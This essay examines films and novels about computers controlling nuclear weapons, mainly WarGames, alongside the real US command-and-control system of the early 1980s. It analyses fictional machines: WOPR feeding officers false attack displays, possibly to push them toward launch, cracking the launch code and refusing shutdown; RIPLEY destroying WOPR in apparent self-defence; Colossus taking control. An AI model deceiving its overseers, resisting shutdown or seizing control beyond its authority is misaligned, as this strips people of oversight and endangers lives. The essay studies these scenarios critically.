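# WarGames and after: how fiction about computers in charge of nuclear weapons shaped expectations of military AI

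## The film, and who could launch nuclear weapons in 1983

Since the early 1960s, novelists and film-makers have told stories in which a machine controls nuclear weapons or sets them off. The best known on screen are *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *WarGames* (1983), *The Terminator* (1984) and the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025). People often refer to these stories when they argue about military artificial intelligence (AI), and President Reagan watched *WarGames* within days of its release. It is much harder to say whether any of them changed what people expected of military computers or what governments did about them. This is partly because the stories mixed real arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons with invented ones, so this section starts with the real ones.

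John Badham directed *WarGames* from a script by Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes, and MGM/UA released it in the United States on 3 June 1983. In the story, too many officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill, so the Air Force hands control of its missile launch centres to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response, also known as Joshua), a computer that simulates nuclear wars. A teenager who thinks he has found a games company's computer starts a simulated war with WOPR, which cannot distinguish the game from an attack and nearly launches the real missiles. The film cost about $12 million. *WarGames (1983)*, a page in the box-office database The Numbers, lists its US takings as $74.4 million. The Numbers' *Top Grossing Movies of 1983* ranks it fifth for the year, with an estimated 23.6 million tickets sold.

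### From the first warning to the launch

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981) described the American system as it stood two years before the film. It is the unclassified edition of a Congressional Budget Office study for the Senate Armed Services Committee, so it gives the official outline without the secret details.

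The process began with the early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers that reported possible missile attacks. Three satellites in fixed positions above the Earth watched for the heat of rocket motors. Large radars on the ground then had to detect the missiles themselves. The Defense Department wanted both kinds of evidence before it treated an attack as confirmed, reasoning that whatever fooled a heat sensor would probably not also fool a radar.

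Judging the reports was the task of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD had begun to link its warning systems into one computer network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. The computers compared each burst of heat with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and the results appeared on screens at NORAD and three other command posts. From there on, people met to talk about it. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, set out three levels of meeting:

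- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the four command posts looked at the data together. They held 78 of these in 1979 for detections that might have threatened North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. The NORAD commander closed each by judging whether there was a threat.
- If he thought there might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could order steps to protect the forces, for instance getting aircraft ready to leave their bases. There were four in 1979 and the first half of 1980.
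- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

Only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons, and he would have had very little time to do so. A missile from Soviet territory needed about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine needed 15 minutes or less. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that confirming the attack and sending out the orders would both use up some of that time.

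His decision would then have gone out as an emergency action message, a coded order in a rigid format. Orders to the bombers and land-based missiles would have gone through Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha, Nebraska, which also kept a general airborne in a command plane around the clock in case an attack destroyed the headquarters. The code proved that the sender had authority, and the forces stood ready to execute any message that met the specifications.

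Two officers in an underground launch centre carried out the order to launch Minuteman missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a centre that controlled ten of the missiles. The officers heard the coded message over a speaker and checked that it was genuine. They opened a small red safe, took out two keys, strapped themselves into their chairs and read the codes aloud to each other. Then they turned the keys in unison, at switches 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both. The missiles would launch only after a second "vote" arrived from another launch centre or from a command plane. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the same sequence. The rule has outlasted the Cold War, and a launch still takes votes from two separate crews in the newer procedure that F.E. Warren Air Force Base's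 *The myth of the big red button* explains. Bombers and submarines had their own procedures.

The Air Force designed the two keys and the second vote to stop an unauthorised launch. Crews checked whether an order was real, but the procedure included no step for them to consider whether it was right. *WarGames* treats the two officers as a possible check of conscience, which is why their removal matters so much to the plot. That reading has some basis, since a person who has to turn a key can always decline, but it was not official policy.

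Computers did most of the work at the start of the chain and very little at the end. They sorted the sensor data, counted the missiles, estimated where they would land and distributed the results. In *False Missile Alerts*, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that short flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary, and that the department had built human safeguards into it because the automated parts would sometimes mislead (Brown, 1980). Brown was suggesting answers to awkward questions about his own department's errors, and his statement that there was no chance of an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data was an assurance, not a test result. Hart and Goldwater, writing from outside the Pentagon, came to much the same view. They wrote that Americans depended on the computers but "we are not controlled by them", since trained people judged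 the data at every step and only those people could direct a response. Their evidence came largely from briefings by the officers who ran the system, so the two documents are less independent than they look.

The film also removes another division in the real system. NORAD judged whether an attack was under way, and a different command, SAC, stood ready to respond. Hart and Goldwater asked a number of people whether one commander should do both and found nobody in favour, although they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. In the film, WOPR both supplies NORAD's picture of the attack and controls the missiles that would answer it, so an error in the first job directly affects the second.

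### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person decides that it should. The Minuteman force of 1983 is a clear example, because the president had to order a launch and officers had to turn their keys before the missiles could ignite.

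With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. No stage of the American launch procedure worked that way, but alerts come fairly close. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that in the present American system, software raises an alert automatically once the readings of two independent sensor systems pass set thresholds. Officers then review the alert and decide whether it goes any further. If weapons were handled the same way, a computer would begin a launch countdown on its own and an officer would be able to cancel it.

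A human is *out of the loop* when they cannot intervene in time, or at all. This happens near the end of the film, when WOPR tries to launch the missiles itself and nobody at NORAD can order it to stop.

These labels can't describe a whole command system at once, because a single network can calculate trajectories with nobody involved, raise alerts under supervision and still need a person's decision to fire anything. The labels also don't show how much thinking the person does. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on *any* indication of a missile attack, so he was in the loop by every definition but had almost nothing to decide. After that month's false alarms, the Air Force told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors, which gave him a judgement to make without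 changing his place in the loop.

Software that informs such a judgement is called *decision support*. It sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options to a person who then decides. When sensors report a launch, for example, it works out each missile's path, likely point of impact and time remaining, and checks the tracks against intelligence records to estimate whether the alarm is genuine. Saltini and colleagues stress that these systems make no launch decisions. This is true, but the systems still influence the decision, because a president with ten minutes has no picture of the attack except the one that the software and the officers have put together.

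The last term, *fail-deadly*, describes a system that launches the attack if somebody breaks it or switches it off. WOPR is fail-deadly, so the officers in the film cannot simply unplug it. The real American network had nearly the opposite weakness. Hamre and colleagues worried that a Soviet strike on a small number of targets (three national command centres, 13 radar sites, a few radio transmitters) would leave the missiles and bombers intact but without orders. If the president died before giving any, only a lawful successor could do so, and they noted that finding that person might take some time. This gap makes a fail-deadly design tempting, because an enemy who knows that retaliation is automatic gains nothing by killing the leadership first. People still suspect the United States of having such a device, often enough that the defence news site The War Zone published a rebuttal, *No,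 The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. "Dead Hand" is the nickname of a Soviet system meant to get a launch order out after the leadership had been destroyed.

### What would show that a story changed minds

In 1983, WOPR's control of the missiles was fictional, but the computerised warning system around it was real. Viewers who came away expecting a computer to start a war might have got the idea from either part of the film, or from newspaper coverage of NORAD's false alarms three years earlier. Ticket sales cannot show which source was responsible. Three kinds of evidence can partly show this, though people who write about the influence of films tend to treat them as interchangeable.

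The most concrete evidence of the film's influence is a documented decision that followed a viewing. An archive may hold the date on which an official saw the film, the question he asked afterwards and the order that resulted, as it does for Reagan and computer security. Such papers can prove the sequence of events, and if somebody recorded at the time why the question came up, they can prove that the film prompted it. They cannot by themselves prove that the decision would not have been made anyway. Officials often have a proposal ready and are waiting for an occasion to put it forward, in which case the film explains the timing of the decision but little of its content. Historians can test for this by looking at what was already under way before the viewing. Senator John Stennis asked for the investigation of NORAD's false alerts in June 1980, when *WarGames* was an unfinished script, so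 the date alone would not show that the film caused a reform of the warning computers in, say, 1984. The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians write up the viewings that led to something and not the many that did not.

A general or campaigner who mentions *WarGames* without explaining it expects the audience to know the story, and a count of such mentions over the years would show whether that expectation is spreading. A mention does not establish where the speaker's opinion came from. The speaker may have formed it on other grounds and picked the film because it saves time, or may be bringing up the film to dismiss it. People who cite the film may also draw different lessons from it. TCM's *War Games*, an article from the film channel Turner Classic Movies, quotes the *Rolling Stone* critic Michael Sragow, who admired the film for showing how far apart political and military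 leaders stand. He took it as a film about the people in charge, which is a different lesson from the one drawn by someone who cites it today against military AI.

Surveys and experiments come closest to testing cause and effect, though experiments do so much better than ordinary surveys. An ordinary survey might find that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more afraid of military AI. But perhaps frightened people seek out such films, or perhaps a third factor, such as age, drives both. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to groups that see different wording or a different order of questions. For example, one group might read a reminder of *The Terminator* before answering while the other does not, a technique psychologists call priming. Since chance alone decided who read the reminder, any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce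 must come from it.

This is a causal finding, but a narrow one. It concerns what some respondents told a researcher a few minutes after reading a sentence or two, and it does not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or changes a vote or a budget. A failure to find any difference is even harder to interpret. The stories may have no influence on opinion, or they may have shaped opinion in both groups decades ago, so that the reminder told nobody anything new. Researchers cannot now recruit a comparison group of adults who grew up without hearing of killer computers.

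## How the computer in WarGames comes to the point of launching

In *WarGames*, a series of failures, most of them small, brings WOPR to the point of launching. At almost every stage, an ordinary precaution would have ended the story early. People who mention the film usually remember the last failure, when the computer tries to start a war by itself, but by then the people at NORAD have already made most of the damaging decisions.

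### From the drill to the lockout

The film opens with a drill that the officers take to be real. Two men arrive at a farmhouse in a snowstorm, pass through a hidden door and lock themselves into an underground launch centre. A warning light comes on by mistake, and they clear it by tapping it. Then a launch order arrives. The senior officer wants confirmation, can't bring himself to turn his key, and whispers an apology while his deputy points a gun at him. The military has run the same test on many crews, and 22% of them failed to launch.

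John McKittrick, who runs the computers at NORAD, decides that the officers are the weak part of the system and proposes taking them "out of the loop". General Beringer, the commander, objects but loses the argument. Electronic relays controlled by WOPR replace the crews.

McKittrick's reasoning is poor even on its own terms. An officer may refuse because he thinks a launch is wrong or because he doubts that the order is genuine, and the 22% figure lumps the two together. There was also a cheaper fix. Suppose that five crews shared a group of missiles and that any two crews could launch all of them. If each crew had a 22% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the missiles would stay in the ground only about one time in a hundred. (In a real war the refusals might not be independent, since the same doubt could strike every crew at once. But a doubt that struck every crew would probably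 deserve some attention.)

WOPR is supposed to launch only on human orders, but the last person who could refuse an order has been removed, and nobody adds another check to replace them. McKittrick also chooses an unsuitable machine for the job. A switch that passed on valid orders would have been enough, but he connects the missiles to a computer that mainly plays simulated wars, with no barrier between the simulations and the launch circuits.

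The next failure is in password security. David Lightman, a high-school student in Seattle, already changes his grades with a password that the school office leaves unguarded. Hoping to find a company's unreleased games, he has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California. Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings* explains that in this technique, known as war dialing, the program hangs up on people who answer and looks for lines with a computer at the other end. One computer does not identify itself but offers a list of games, from chess to "Global Thermonuclear War". Two hacker friends tell David that designers often leave themselves a back door, a private password that bypasses the normal ones. He reads up on the designer, Stephen Falken, and tries the name of Falken's dead son, Joshua.

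Any of several routine measures would have kept David out. NORAD believes that Falken is dead, but nobody has removed his backdoor into the system. An outside telephone line connects to the computer that controls the missiles, and a stranger can log in by guessing a one-word password.

David plays the Soviet side and targets Las Vegas and Seattle. At NORAD the screens fill with incoming missiles. Radar has picked them up, but Beringer complains that the satellites reported no launch. In the real system of the time, such a mismatch would have been a reason to doubt the alarm. Beringer readies his own missiles anyway, and the bombers start to take off. Then McKittrick's staff work out that they are looking at a simulation.

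David has cut the connection and everyone assumes the game has ended, but WOPR keeps playing. No rule requires an exercise to end when the person who started it leaves, and nobody at NORAD is responsible for checking what the machine is still running. The investigators concentrate on catching the intruder and make little effort to find out what he started. The FBI finds David and brings him to Cheyenne Mountain, where he realises what is happening. McKittrick thinks he is working for the Soviets and does not listen.

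WOPR meanwhile sends reports of Soviet bombers and submarines to NORAD's screens, and Beringer responds by raising the DEFCON level, the scale of military readiness that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for imminent war. One safeguard remains, because the system accepts a launch code only at DEFCON 1. But Beringer sets the level based on what WOPR shows him, so the machine can get past this safeguard by alarming him enough. When his staff discover that somebody has taken the codes from the file of launch orders, McKittrick offers to change them within the hour. Beringer goes to DEFCON 3 as a precaution, which brings the system closer to the level at which it will accept a launch code.

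The last false attack puts some 300 missiles on the screens, and this time the satellite and radar data match. An officer checks for a malfunction and finds none, somebody asks whether it is an exercise, and Beringer practically begs McKittrick to tell him that it is another simulation. McKittrick says it isn't. These are the right questions, but NORAD can answer them only with data that has passed through WOPR, which can alter it.

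David has fetched Falken from his retreat off the Oregon coast, and Falken persuades Beringer to hold back and wait for the first impacts. When Elmendorf, Grand Forks and Loring air bases should already have been destroyed, people at all three report that nothing has happened.

*Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel 2021), an essay on the film and the history of computer games, treats this scene as the first of two climaxes. The division is useful because the danger changes between them. Up to this point the risk has been that people would believe the screens, and it passes when they stop believing them. In the second climax, WOPR starts searching for the launch code so that it can fire the missiles itself, whatever anyone believes, and it rejects every attempt to log in and cancel. Beringer wants to unplug it, but his advisers explain that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown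 as the destruction of NORAD and carry out their last instructions. WOPR is therefore fail-deadly, and its designers have left no safe way to turn it off. If officers had still been in the launch centres, Beringer could have telephoned them and told them not to turn their keys.

Viewers have proposed other ways to stop the launch. The blog Computational Complexity (2023) suggested unplugging the computers in the silos. A reader replied that the film rules this out, since there are over a thousand missiles and no time, and suggested standing down from DEFCON 1 so that no launch code would work. By McKittrick's account that should have worked, and the film doesn't explain why nobody tries it. Perhaps WOPR would have rejected the change, as it rejected everything else.

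### What WOPR is trying to do

McKittrick unintentionally describes WOPR's motive when he shows the machine to his visitors. It constantly fights the Third World War as a game, estimating Soviet responses, adding up the damage and the dead, and it "looks for ways to improve the score". This motive is enough to explain everything that happens later. Unlike Colossus and Skynet in the *Terminator* films, WOPR has no grievance against people and no ambition to rule them. It doesn't even prefer nuclear war to other games, since it suggests chess to David before he insists on Global Thermonuclear War.

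During the crisis David asks WOPR whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?" The line is close to a literal description of how such a program would work, though many viewers take it as sinister. A simulator keeps a record of the state of the world (so many missiles in their silos, so many in the air) and rules for updating it. The order "launch" changes that record. Once McKittrick has connected the relays, the same order also fires a missile in Montana or North Dakota, but the program's rules and scoring stay the same.

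WOPR's reason for sending NORAD a false attack is less clear. It may only be running a training simulation, which has to show the opponent's moves. After David hangs up, nobody else is there to make them, so WOPR plays both sides and displays the result as usual. Or it may be deceiving the officers, frightening them into going to DEFCON 1 because it cannot launch until they do. The search for the codes fits this second explanation better, because WOPR turns to it after the officers have refused to act. But deceiving somebody normally involves knowing that what you tell them is false, and WOPR cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one. It might instead have found, over many games, that certain displays are followed by a higher alert level, which would make it just as dangerous without giving it any idea that it was lying.

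Falken tells Beringer that the screens show "a computer-enhanced hallucination", and the technology news site IT Brew has pointed out how familiar this vocabulary now sounds. The resemblance is mostly verbal. People today use "hallucination" when a language model states something false as fact. WOPR's attack is a sound simulation, but the officers on duty see it without a label identifying it as one.

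Critics have often seen WOPR as a child. Mandel quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who compared it to "a game-playing child" with no understanding of reality and no stake in it. She disagrees, arguing that computer games have always mixed what happens on the screen with what happens to the player, so WOPR's "What's the difference?" is a better question than David's. This may well be right about games, but it is much less persuasive about missiles, because the first climax depends entirely on the difference between the simulated attack and reality, where three air bases are still standing.

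### Guessing the launch code

The code that WOPR searches for has ten characters, each a letter or a digit. With 36 possibilities for each character, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible codes. A computer that tried a million codes a second would need about 116 years to try them all, and 58 years on average to find the right one, so the code would have been a reasonable lock.

On screen, however, WOPR finds the characters one at a time, and each stays fixed once it is right. A viewer's note on the film database IMDb lists this as an error, because 360 tries would then be enough to find the entire code. The possibilities no longer multiply, so WOPR needs at most 36 tries for each of the ten characters. If it could test all ten positions at once, it would need at most 36 tries in total. It could enter ten A's, then ten B's, and so on, noting each time which positions were correct.

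The scene does not make sense with either kind of lock. If WOPR had to guess the whole code at once, it would have almost no chance of finding it that night. If the lock confirms each character, one try per second would finish the search in six minutes, and a computer able to simulate a world war would finish it almost instantly. Presumably the film-makers had WOPR find the code one character at a time because an audience can follow this as a kind of countdown.

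The lock lacks two simple safeguards. It should not reveal which part of a wrong code was correct, and it should stop accepting codes after a few failures. The second safeguard would defeat both kinds of search.

### Does tic-tac-toe teach the lesson?

While WOPR is still searching for the launch code, David and Falken get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself. Every game is a draw. WOPR obtains the code, but then quickly runs through all its plans for nuclear war and finds no winner in any of them. It concludes that nuclear war is a strange game in which "the only winning move is not ...", gives up control of the missiles and proposes chess. The conclusion is appealing, but it does not follow from tic-tac-toe. WIRED's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the production, reports that audiences in 1983 applauded the line about not playing.

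If a win at tic-tac-toe scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the game is worth 0 to both players, because two players who make no mistakes will always draw. A computer can verify this by checking every sequence of moves, since there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. Whether the players should play at all depends on the score for not playing, which the rules of tic-tac-toe don't provide. If not playing is also worth 0, a player has no reason to stop and a slight reason to continue, because someone who plays perfectly can't lose and the opponent might make a mistake.

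Earlier in the film, Falken asks Jennifer, David's friend, why she no longer plays tic-tac-toe, and she says that it is boring and always ends in a tie. Her boredom is a reason to quit that comes from outside the game. She would rather do something else than play to a draw, so it makes sense for her to give up the game.

The same question decides what WOPR should do about nuclear war. The following scores are invented for the illustration:

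| Outcome | If only winning counts | If destruction counts as well |
|---|---|---|
| WOPR's side wins | 1 | 1 |
| Both sides are destroyed | 0 | −100 |
| No war | 0 | 0 |

With the scores in the middle column, launching is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance of winning. With those in the right-hand column, launching makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 99%. The chance is zero in WOPR's simulations, so with these scores it should stop, even if the penalty for destruction were one point instead of 100. The lesson therefore holds only if mutual destruction ranks below not playing. The war room screens show "WINNER: NONE" after each simulated war, which is compatible with either column.

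The film gives some evidence that WOPR ranks the outcomes in this way. McKittrick says the machine counts the dead, and deaths may lower its score. But if they had lowered it enough, WOPR would have concluded that it should stop without needing tic-tac-toe. It had fought this war day and night for years without reaching that conclusion, and Falken admits that he never managed to teach it futility.

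A more generous interpretation is that WOPR had assumed every game could be won, and so took each failure as a reason to try another plan. It then learns from tic-tac-toe that a game may have no winning strategy. This explains quite well why WOPR stops searching for a way to win, but not why it prefers peace to a draw in which everybody dies when it has the launch code.

The offer of chess suggests an answer. If WOPR likes games it can win, and time spent on one game is time lost for another, it has a reason to abandon a hopeless game for a more promising one. (Perfect play in chess may also lead to a draw, but nobody has proved it.) This explanation fits everything else we see of the machine. It also means that WOPR has learned nothing about the value of human life and would presumably launch if it found a war it expected to win.

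Tic-tac-toe also differs from nuclear war because there is no game if Jennifer refuses to play, while a country that declines to fight can still be attacked. Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, traces the ideas behind Falken's career to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where analysts applied game theory to nuclear strategy in the 1950s. He says this work led to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower will strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. "Not to play" is good advice about striking first, but it doesn't cover how to answer an attack, and the doctrine depends on each side expecting the other to answer.

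No one can work through nuclear war move by move, as WOPR does with tic-tac-toe. McKittrick says that the machine *estimates* Soviet responses. Its finding that every plan ends without a winner depends on those estimates, and a planner with different ones could dispute it. Grasso points to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who argued in 1960 that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but survivable, and who estimated the number of dead much as WOPR does. Mandel connects Falken's complaint that the war room believes in winning and in "acceptable losses" with PD-59, a directive that President Carter signed in July 1980. She reads it as imagining a war that the United States could win. The passage she quotes is somewhat more modest. The goal it describes is to deny the enemy his aims and make his losses greater than his gains. This is also a way of keeping score, but a different one from asking whether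 anyone has won.

So the film does not really give an argument for its conclusion. WOPR's reasoning is sound with the added premise that mutual destruction is worse than no war, which the people applauding in 1983 already believed.

### How the script came about

*WarGames* began in 1979 as *The Genius*, an idea the writers Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes had for a script about a dying scientist and the rebellious boy who is the only person able to understand him. Lasker had seen a television programme about Stephen Hawking and wondered what would happen if Hawking solved the great problem of physics but could no longer tell anyone. According to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, the producer Leonard Goldberg liked the idea and approved a period of research.

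That research changed the film's subject. At the Stanford Research Institute the writers met Peter Schwartz, a futurist, who told them about a new subculture of very bright teenagers who would later be called hackers. Schwartz recalled in WIRED's history that these teenagers played games about blowing up the world, and that his own institute was running computerised war games for the military. He connected the two for the writers, which gave them a boy who plays a war game and a military that does the same.

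Lasker and Parkes still needed a way for the boy to get into the computer. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that a colleague of Parkes told them computers could connect over telephone lines, which neither of them had known. Lasker also lived near RAND and began to spend time in its library, where he got to know Willis Ware, the computer scientist whose advice made the plot credible. Ware told him that NORAD claimed its computers were invulnerable and cut off from the outside world, but that this was nonsense because people there would leave a line open so that they could work from home at the weekend.

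Ware was a good person to ask because he ran RAND's computer science department and had written an early paper on the risks of what he called "on-line" networks, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan (Kaplan (2016)). Ware argued that a computer in a locked room was safe enough, but that once many users could reach it from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and read both open and secret files. Still, his remark to the writers is weak evidence about NORAD itself. Lasker was repeating it decades later, and in his version Ware speaks of what people generally do, not of any particular line into Cheyenne Mountain. The remark does show that the writers had expert support for the least believable part of David's adventure.

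Two hackers helped the writers with the details. John Draper, famous for making free telephone calls with a toy whistle, described how he dialled number after number until a computer answered. David Scott Lewis, on whom the writers partly modelled David Lightman, took calls from Lasker in the middle of the night. When Lasker asked him whether a computer could be made to play games with itself, Lewis replied that it could if you set the number of players to zero, and the film uses this idea in its ending.

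WOPR went through several versions. In one, the boy uses his computer to befriend somebody he knows as Uncle Ollie. Ollie is really OLI, the Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, a defensive laser in space run by an intelligent program. Parkes told WIRED that he did a lot of research on lasers but that the idea was too speculative to work. Lewis also remembers hoping for a story about a space shield, and he dates his meeting with the writers to the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" plan. He must be mistaken about the date, since Reagan announced the plan only a few months before the film opened. That error is a reason for some caution about the rest of these recollections.

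Accounts of the visit to NORAD differ. WIRED dates it to the summer of 1980, while Lasker told MEL Magazine that most of the research took place in 1979. The date matters a little because in the summer of 1980 the officers would have had that June's false alarms fresh in their minds. At the end of the tour, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the two writers he had heard they were making a film about him and took them for a drink. He became the model for Beringer. In both histories he approves of their message and says that he sleeps well knowing he is in charge. Only in the later one does he talk about keeping humans in the loop and complain that the Defense Department keeps pressing him to remove them to speed things up. Both versions come from Lasker, so the second does not confirm the first. Hartinger may well have used those words, but Lasker's memory may also have picked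 up a phrase that became common later.

Falken, a computer scientist in the film, was still an astrophysicist in the script's second draft. The writers imagined John Lennon in the part until Lennon's murder in December 1980. Martin Brest, the first director, thought that a Falken who used a wheelchair would remind people too much of *Dr. Strangelove* once he reached the war room, and he began to rework the character. John Badham, who replaced Brest, kept computer experts on the set but overruled them when accuracy got in the way of the story. They wanted David to go through a proper login procedure, but Badham thought it would take too long to hold the audience's attention.

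The writers learned mostly about how David gets into the computer from experts, and largely invented the part in which the computer takes over the missiles. Draper, who advised on the set, told WIRED that finding a company's computer by scanning telephone numbers was real but that WOPR was "silly". Neither oral history credits any adviser with the relays that replace the crews, the silos that fire if WOPR stops working, or the code that WOPR works out one character at a time. The closest thing to a source for the automated launch is Hartinger's complaint about his superiors, if he made it. But the pressure he described came from a wish for speed, whereas McKittrick automates the missiles because too many officers have refused to fire them.

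## Other fictional computers that control nuclear weapons

McKittrick connects WOPR to the missiles because his officers might refuse to fire. In other stories, people hand over nuclear weapons for different reasons, to machines with aims that WOPR lacks or with no aims at all. It helps to sort these stories by the machine's aims, because switching off the system is the right response when a part has failed but may start the war if the machine will kill to stay on.

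### Machines without aims of their own

The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* in three parts in October 1962, and the book came out on the 22nd, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Sidney Lumet's 1964 film has essentially the same plot.

An unknown aircraft approaches North America, and SAC sends its bombers to wait for orders at "fail-safe" points outside Soviet airspace. The bombers must turn back unless a box on board receives an attack code, so a communications failure should be harmless. The aircraft turns out to be an off-course airliner, but an electronic fault has sent the attack code to one group of bombers. Their commander, Colonel Grady, cannot check the order because the Soviets are jamming his radio. He concludes that war has begun and heads for Moscow. When the radio works again, in the novel the president tells him that there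 is no war, and in the film his wife begs him to turn back. He ignores them because he has been trained to treat a late recall as a Soviet trick.

In *Fail-Safe*, people decide whether to attack, and the electronics only carry the decision from headquarters to the cockpit. The designers assumed that somebody had given any order that arrived there. When an order arrives that nobody gave, a sensible precaution makes the error permanent. An enemy could fake a recall to turn back a real attack, so crews learn to disbelieve all recalls, including true ones. Grady is as free to refuse as the officers whom McKittrick replaces, and he bombs Moscow because he follows his training exactly.

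In Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*, a congressman touring the bomber headquarters asks an electronics manufacturer who is responsible for machines this fast and complicated, and the man says no one is. The Defense Department refused to help Lumet, and the film ends with a notice that the department and the Air Force say their safeguards make such an accident impossible.

The president helps the Soviets shoot at his own bombers. When it becomes clear that one will get through, he offers to have an American pilot destroy New York, so that the Soviet leader can accept the loss of Moscow as an accident. The worst idea in the story comes from one of his human advisers, the strategist Groeteschele, who has urged him to follow up the error with an all-out attack. The president turns this advice down.

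Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* came out nine months before Lumet's film and resembles it closely. Kubrick took his plot from *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel by Peter George, and the two men sued over the novel's likeness to *Fail-Safe*, then settled out of court. Columbia Pictures distributed both films, and Kubrick insisted that his appear first. Specialists still discuss Kubrick's film, as in *Nuclear War on Film* (Anderson, Parcover and Wiley, 2026), a podcast episode from the defence site War on the Rocks that covers it together with *WarGames* and *The Brink of War* before turning to AI and nuclear escalation.

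In Kubrick's version a deranged general, not an electronic fault, sends the bombers. Their radios accept only messages that begin with a secret prefix, and he kills himself without revealing it. An aide works out the prefix and most of the bombers turn back, but a Soviet missile has wrecked the radio on one of them, so its crew never hears the recall.

In *Dr. Strangelove*, Soviet computers will set off a store of buried bombs if a nuclear weapon strikes the Soviet Union, and the fallout will kill everything on Earth. The computers will also set off the bombs if anybody tries to disarm the system, which makes it fail-deadly, as WOPR would later be. The Soviet ambassador explains that the system cost far less than the arms race and that his government had read that the Americans were building one too. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, says a computer has to be in charge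 because an enemy may doubt that people would really choose to end the world, and a machine that "rules out human meddling" removes that doubt.

There is a real argument for making retaliation automatic. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the victim did not retaliate and lose L if the victim did, and he puts the probability of retaliation at *p*. The attack looks worthwhile to him when (1 − *p*)G is greater than *p*L. If the victim's leaders might hesitate, *p* is below 1, and a large enough G can still tempt him. An automatic system raises *p* to 1, and then no gain is large enough to justify attacking.

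But *p* is the attacker's own estimate, and the Soviets have told nobody about the machine, which they planned to announce the following Monday. Until then, as Dr. Strangelove points out, they bear the full risk of having it without deterring anyone.

Even an announced machine would have been dangerous, though his objection suggests otherwise. It might deter a government that weighs gains against losses, but it would not prevent accidents. If there were, to invent a figure, a 1% chance each year of a nuclear weapon striking Soviet soil through a fault or a mad officer, the chance of at least one such strike over 50 years would be about 40%. With people in charge, a strike might end as *Fail-Safe* does, with two cities destroyed, but the doomsday machine would end everything, because it applies its rule whatever the cause.

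*WarGames: The Dead Code*, a 2008 direct-to-DVD sequel, replaces the Soviets with terrorists. The American government runs an online gambling site with games about terrorist attacks, and a computer called RIPLEY studies the players to find terrorists among them. Will, a student who plays with money he has taken from a neighbour's account, does well. RIPLEY misreads the evidence about him and seizes control of a drone that carries a nuclear warhead. Falken comes out of hiding to help, and WOPR, which now runs part of the power grid, helps too.

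It is debatable whether RIPLEY has aims of its own, but it seems simpler to suppose that it has the task of eliminating threats and counts anyone who interferes as another threat. When WOPR tries to swamp it with games, RIPLEY restarts to clear the attack and then destroys the building that houses WOPR, which looks like self-defence. But it then aims the warhead at Washington, in effect trying to destroy itself, which a machine that wanted to survive would not do.

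Oguz (2025), in *Authoritarian Recursions*, a critical essay on AI in schools, war and the media, describes this kind of loop in military automation. A system classifies threats based on its earlier encounters, and its assumptions come to be treated as facts. Oguz illustrates the loop with Skynet, as a warning rather than a prediction. RIPLEY would have been a better example, because the early *Terminator* films show almost nothing about what Skynet learns or what data it learns from, whereas the plot of *The Dead Code* depends on a surveillance program misinterpreting a harmless person's behaviour as a sign of guilt.

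WOPR finally plays out a series of nuclear attacks with RIPLEY until RIPLEY learns that they are futile and gives up. The lesson leaves the same gap in logic as it did in the 1983 film. RIPLEY's job was to find terrorists, and learning that nobody wins a nuclear war is no reason to stop looking for them.

### Machines that rule

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the president of a future United States of North America gives a computer permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons and is glad to be rid of the burden. His government reasons that a computer has no emotions and that no enemy can reach this one, which lies deep inside the Rocky Mountains. In Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer also has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. McKittrick turns to a computer because he is afraid that people will be too soft-hearted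 to fire, while Jones's president has the nearly opposite worry that they may be too emotional to be trusted with the decision.

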